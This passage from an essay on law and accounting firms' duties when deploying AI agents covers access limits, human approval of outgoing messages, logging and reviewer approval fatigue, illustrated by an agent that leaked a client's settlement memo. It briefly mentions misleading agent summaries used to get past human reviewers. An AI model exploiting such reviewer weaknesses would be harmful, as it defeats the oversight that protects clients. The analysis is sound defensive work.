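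The firm would also need to know how often people make the same mistake, and the main results of these experiments don't include people doing the same tasks. People also send emails to the wrong recipient, which Britain's data protection regulator regularly lists among the most common incidents that organizations report. An agent that made fewer mistakes per message than an associate might be a reasonable choice, although it could still leak more in total if it sent many more messages.

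If client A sued, this evidence would help show that the leak was foreseeable. An expert could point to the tests involving Volono Labs and the commercial lease, in which researchers anticipated or observed almost the same mistake. The expert couldn't honestly tell a jury that the firm's agent had a 30% or a 90% chance of making it. But the comment to Rule 1.6 doesn't require a precise probability, and its other factors already weigh against the firm.

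## Turning the duties into limits on an agent

A firm can restrict what its agent can open and send even if it can't measure how often the agent leaks. No binding rule sets out those restrictions in full, so the firm has to work them out from its existing duties. Wherever possible, it should build them into the software's permissions, because telling an agent to be careful reduces leaks by an unpredictable amount.

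### From each duty to a limit

**Access by matter.** The duty of confidentiality covers everything about a representation, so an agent working for one client should be able to open only that client's files. Ethical screens require the same limit, because a firm can't honestly certify a screen if its agent can search the files on both sides. The simplest method is to give the agent its own account, so that the firm can grant access to one folder when a task begins and withdraw it when the task ends. An agent that uses an associate's login can open the files of every client she works for. The agent's memory needs the same boundary, since notes from one client's case could otherwise turn up in another's. Tax preparers must also limit what the agent uses return information for, because federal law restricts its use even inside the firm.

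**An agent may draft messages to outsiders, but a person must release them.** California's guidance requires both safeguards and human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm. In other states, the factors in the comment to Rule 1.6 favor the same precautions. An agent can also disclose client information through a web search, for example by typing "Riverside Bakery can't make March payroll" into a search engine. Nobody will approve every search, so the firm has to either turn off web search while the agent has client files open or block queries that contain client names.

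**Provider terms.** The ethics opinions and the accountants' code both require a firm to check its vendor, and the firm should finish that check before connecting any client folder. In California, the firm also has to meet Senate Bill 574's condition on who can see the data. The statute's definition of personal identifying information, in GovBuddy's copy, includes financial information, dates of birth, and the addresses and phone numbers of parties. Most client folders contain at least one of these. The firm also needs to list the outside services the agent may use, because a contract with the agent's maker doesn't bind a translation website the agent finds on its own.

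One lawyer or accountant should approve each agent's permissions, read its logs and have the power to switch it off. The supervision rules apply to every manager in a firm, and in a small partnership each may assume that another has checked the settings. The job continues after installation, and the State Bar of California treats periodic reassessment as part of competence because updates can change how a system behaves. Morris would let individual lawyers rely on tools the firm has approved unless they see warning signs, while managers remain responsible for configuration and monitoring. That division is sensible, but it only works if the managers have checked the configuration.

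Under the rules on accidental disclosure, a firm that wants to keep privilege must act promptly. It must also tell the client, and perhaps a regulator and its insurer. A useful recall and notice plan fits on one page and states who suspends the agent's permission to send, who writes to the recipient claiming privilege, and whom the firm must notify by what date. In federal litigation, the firm should already have asked for a Rule 502(d) order. Someone also has to read the agent's sent mail every day, because the firm can't act on a mistake until someone notices it.

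### The Colorado list and Morris's scale

A task force of the Colorado Bar Association reached a similar list in 2026. Its findings appear in the July 24 agenda of a Colorado Supreme Court (2026) committee on the lawyers' ethics rules. The task force wants extra scrutiny for systems that act with substantial autonomy, connect to a firm's systems, open client files, send messages or trigger actions on other platforms. For these it recommends:

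- scoped access, which means opening only what the task requires
- human approval gates
- logging
- monitoring, so that somebody notices what the logs record
- masking or anonymizing sensitive data
- clear boundaries on where the firm uses the system

The task force is concerned about agents that combine broad permissions with limited supervision and weak guardrails, not about agents as such. It also warns of a danger beyond confidentiality, which it calls "apparent authority". If an agent answers a settlement offer with "that works for our client" from a lawyer's own address, the other side may reasonably believe that the lawyer agreed. An approval gate is therefore useful even for messages that contain no secrets.

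These recommendations cover what the bar association should tell its members, and they are not binding. The task force notes that some people on it may not support every recommendation. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, the magistrate judge who decided *Morgan*, is a member of the task force.

The task force wants scrutiny to rise with the sensitivity of the data and the system's power to act, but the Colorado list doesn't specify how strict each safeguard should be for a given task. Morris's more detailed proposal to California's ethics committee would scale review to the importance of the task, the system's autonomy and access, whether a lawyer can trace its sources, whether the result goes outside the firm, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how serious an error would be. For example, a reformatted brief would need only a glance, while an email that an agent wrote and addressed by itself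 would need approval before it was sent.

Morris also drafted wording for the comment to Rule 5.1, under which reasonable measures may include "meaningful lawyer approval before material external communications". His approach is better than checking everything or checking only the final product, but his wording has two weaknesses.

He includes reversibility in his argument but omits it from the text he proposes for the rules. It is probably the most useful factor on his list for confidentiality, because a firm can restore a folder that an agent renamed but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential number to an opponent. The proposed text does mention external effects and the foreseeable consequences of error, which partly overlap with reversibility.

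The word "material" is harder to apply. A reminder about a late document looks immaterial, so a firm that sorts its agent's work by type of task would let the reminder go out unreviewed. In A's case the attachment made it material, which nobody could have known from the task alone. A firm that adopts Morris's scale should apply it to the finished message, and treat any attachment or any text from a client's file as material.

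### Approving every action or setting bounds in advance

Lawyers disagree about how much a person should approve while an agent works. The Alabama State Bar's guidance, read literally, requires a human checkpoint before any action. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, favors setting limits before the agent starts, so that lawyers don't exhaust themselves with reactive checking.

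Steven Cordero, whose article on Akerman's website is the source of the ten commandments that Alabama's bar reproduces, argues that denying agents information or tasks would undermine their potential, and that they should have "free range" under built-in ethical principles. His proposal isn't a workable substitute for permissions, because he accepts that agents may not follow those principles, and his own commandment on access to nonpublic information is the kind of restriction he argues against.

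Filevine's position is closer to Alabama's than it first appears, because its checklist bars any agent from emailing a client, opposing counsel or a court until a person clicks to release the message. The two disagree about the searching, reading and drafting that happen before a message is sent.

The main argument against requiring constant approval is that people stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this "approval fatigue" and people's tendency to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both companies would like their products to interrupt users less, but they are also admitting a weakness in a safeguard they rely on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026)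 illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers five hundred. The second system's reviewer wears out and starts approving everything, although most people would guess that this system is safer.

People miss errors even when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they used the usual step-by-step display. A redesigned display helped them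 find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. People in one group abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases, and people in the other did so in 3.9%. But the experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a problem that hadn't been pointed out to them.

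The best argument for human review comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Nine of the studies it collected found that people relied too much on automated advice, and four didn't. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in their judgments. All four that found no such bias tested experts on tasks suited to their field. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

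None of these studies tested a lawyer checking outgoing mail. An associate who opens a memo containing her own client's lowest settlement figure will almost certainly recognize it, which is much easier than finding a hidden defect in unfamiliar code. The danger is that she won't open it, so the approval window should display the attachment itself, not an icon she has to click. It should also show the message rather than the agent's summary of it. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past reviewers, and an agent's account of its own work can be wrong even without an attack.

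Some products already apply different controls to different actions. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's document on Operator describes an early web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it happens. A law firm could use that feature to require a person to choose every attachment.

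The evidence supports setting limits in advance on what an agent can search and read, and requiring human approval only for messages that carry client information out of the firm. An agent searches and reads too often for anyone to approve each action carefully, and additional approvals take attention the reviewer needs for the outgoing messages.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm's agent sends 200 messages each working day, and 0.5% of them give client information to the wrong person. That is one error a day, or 250 in a year of 250 working days. The firm is considering a reviewer who would catch 80% of these errors and a list of permitted recipients that would block 90% of these errors.

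| Safeguards | Errors that get out in a year | Review time in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | None |
| Reviewer only | 50 | 833 hours |
| Recipient list only | 25 | None |
| Recipient list, then reviewer | 5 | About 830 hours |

At an assumed one minute a message, review takes three hours and twenty minutes a day. If a paralegal who costs $40 an hour does it, the firm pays about $33,000 a year.

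Without the list, the reviewer prevents 200 errors, at a little over four hours of work per error. With the list, almost the same amount of work prevents only 20, at about 42 hours or $1,700 per error. Leben reads the comment to Rule 1.6 as a test of how much extra risk a safeguard removes, and by that test the list clearly takes priority over review. Review may still be worth its cost. Client A could probably prove a loss of $65,000, so review covers its cost if about one in forty of the errors it prevents would have been that expensive.

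The figure of five errors depends on the assumption, probably false, that the reviewer catches the errors the list lets through as often as she catches the rest. The list blocks messages to unfamiliar addresses, which are also the ones a person notices most easily. The remaining 25 errors are messages with the wrong contents, sent to people the firm does write to. If the reviewer catches only 40% of those, 15 get out. In the worst case, all 25 are among the 50 she would have missed anyway, and she catches none of them in her 830 hours of review.

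One mistake can also defeat both safeguards. If the firm's address book has an old email address for a client, the list permits it and the reviewer sees a familiar name. Errors may also cluster if, for example, a vendor's update causes a hundred in one afternoon, when the reviewer has the least time for each. On an ordinary day, with the list in place, she sees about 2,000 good messages for every bad one, a ratio that produces approval fatigue.

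A firm can measure this rate, rather than assume 80%, by planting a few wrong attachments in the approval queue, with delivery disabled, and counting how many its reviewer stops.

### Logs that prove supervision and hold secrets

A firm needs records to show that it supervised its agent. Daily Journal's *COPRAC's AI warning highlights legal industry's accountability gap* advises lawyers to record what they reviewed and approved, so they can always answer "Who approved this?" Accountants have an even stronger reason to keep records, because they are expected under their code to demonstrate their safeguards, and the Safeguards Rule requires tax preparers to log what users do.

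But a full log repeats client information, and other people may demand it. A lawyer's log of case preparation should have at least as good a claim to work-product protection as the self-represented litigants' chats in *Warner* and *Morgan*. Still, the order to disclose an expert's prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation* shows that the protection doesn't cover everything. If client A sues the firm, the firm can't withhold the log by claiming A's own privilege, but it also can't simply hand the log over if it covers other clients.

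Filevine recommends saving the reasoning log of every high-stakes task in the client's permanent file, while Morris warns against a universal duty to preserve every prompt. Morris has the better view, partly because a reasoning log is a model's own account of its work. To prove supervision, a firm needs to show what the agent did and who allowed it.

The firm can keep two records for each client. A short one would list each action, its time, the recipient, a reference number for any document, the permissions in force and the person who approved the action. This record contains little that an opponent could use, and the firm can keep it as long as the client's file. The full record, with passages from documents and the agent's notes, would have the same access limits as the client's file, and the firm would delete it after a few weeks. The firm has to stop deleting records once a lawsuit or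 complaint is reasonably foreseeable, which after a leak like A's means the same day.

With only the short record, if a problem comes to light six months later, the firm will know that the agent opened a document but perhaps not why. Firms still testing an agent may reasonably keep the full record longer.

### What small firms can afford

Leben objects that ethics guidance on AI tends to treat the most secure commercial product as the minimum. Large firms have staff who negotiate retention periods and audit rights, while a solo lawyer usually gets the vendor's standard terms. The comment to Rule 1.6 includes cost among its factors, but Leben points out that Opinion 512 omits it when listing them. He found no formal opinion that applies the cost factor to the choice between consumer and enterprise AI products.

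Leben's example is a solo lawyer with a paid consumer subscription whose terms rule out training on her data, limit how long the vendor keeps it and restrict who can see it. She enters only what each task needs and gets consent where the matter calls for it. Leben thinks she has made reasonable efforts, and under the Model Rules he is probably right. In California she also has to satisfy Senate Bill 574, whose access condition applies regardless of cost. Choosing carefully what to enter won't satisfy that condition if the vendor's terms don't require everyone with access to keep the data confidential.

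If small firms give up AI tools because they can't afford the approved kind, their clients are also affected, because they pay for more hours or go without a lawyer. The Colorado task force found that small firms may gain the most from these tools but are also the most exposed to their risks. It suggests using outside technology providers if a firm has no technology staff of its own, and choosing products with strong default protections.

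Leben's objection is much weaker against limits on what an agent may send. A more secure subscription costs money every month, but many products let a firm block an agent from sending messages, or limit its access to one folder, at no extra charge. Review time grows with the number of messages. At a minute per message, a three-lawyer firm whose agent drafts 20 a day would spend about 83 hours a year on review, though its lawyers would have spent some of that time on the messages even without the agent.

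The Colorado task force also advises small firms to avoid configurations they can't supervise. This is a better test than the product's price. A firm with nobody to read an agent's outgoing mail can still use the agent to search and draft, but it shouldn't let the agent send anything. Its clients lose little from this restriction.

### Which limit would have stopped the misdirected file

Several of these limits would have made no difference to client A. Limiting the agent's access by matter would not have helped, because the memo came from A's own file. A list of permitted recipients would have included the accountant, since the firm had a good reason to write to him. Masking might have removed A's taxpayer number but would have left the lowest sum A would accept. Better vendor terms would have protected only the copy in the vendor's log.

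Filevine's release rule, as written, would not have covered the email either, because it applies to messages to a client, opposing counsel or a court, and the recipient was the other side's accountant. A firm that copies such a rule should apply it to messages to anyone outside the firm.

If the associate had been required to approve the message before it was sent, she would have stopped the memo, provided she opened the attachment. The reminder would have waited until she came out of her meeting, which would have done no harm. If she had read only the text before approving, the memo would have gone out with her permission, and the firm's position would have been slightly worse than it is now.

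A narrower limit would have been more reliable. The agent didn't need to attach anything to ask for a missing document, so the firm could have blocked attachments to outsiders unless a person added them. The agent could still have copied a figure from the memo into the body of its email. To prevent that, the firm would have had to keep its advice to A in a folder the agent couldn't open. Together, these settings would have kept the agent within what A had impliedly authorized.

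If a named person had been responsible for approving the agent's permissions, they might have prevented the leak before the associate gave any instruction. The product already had an approval point, and that person should have noticed that it was switched off.
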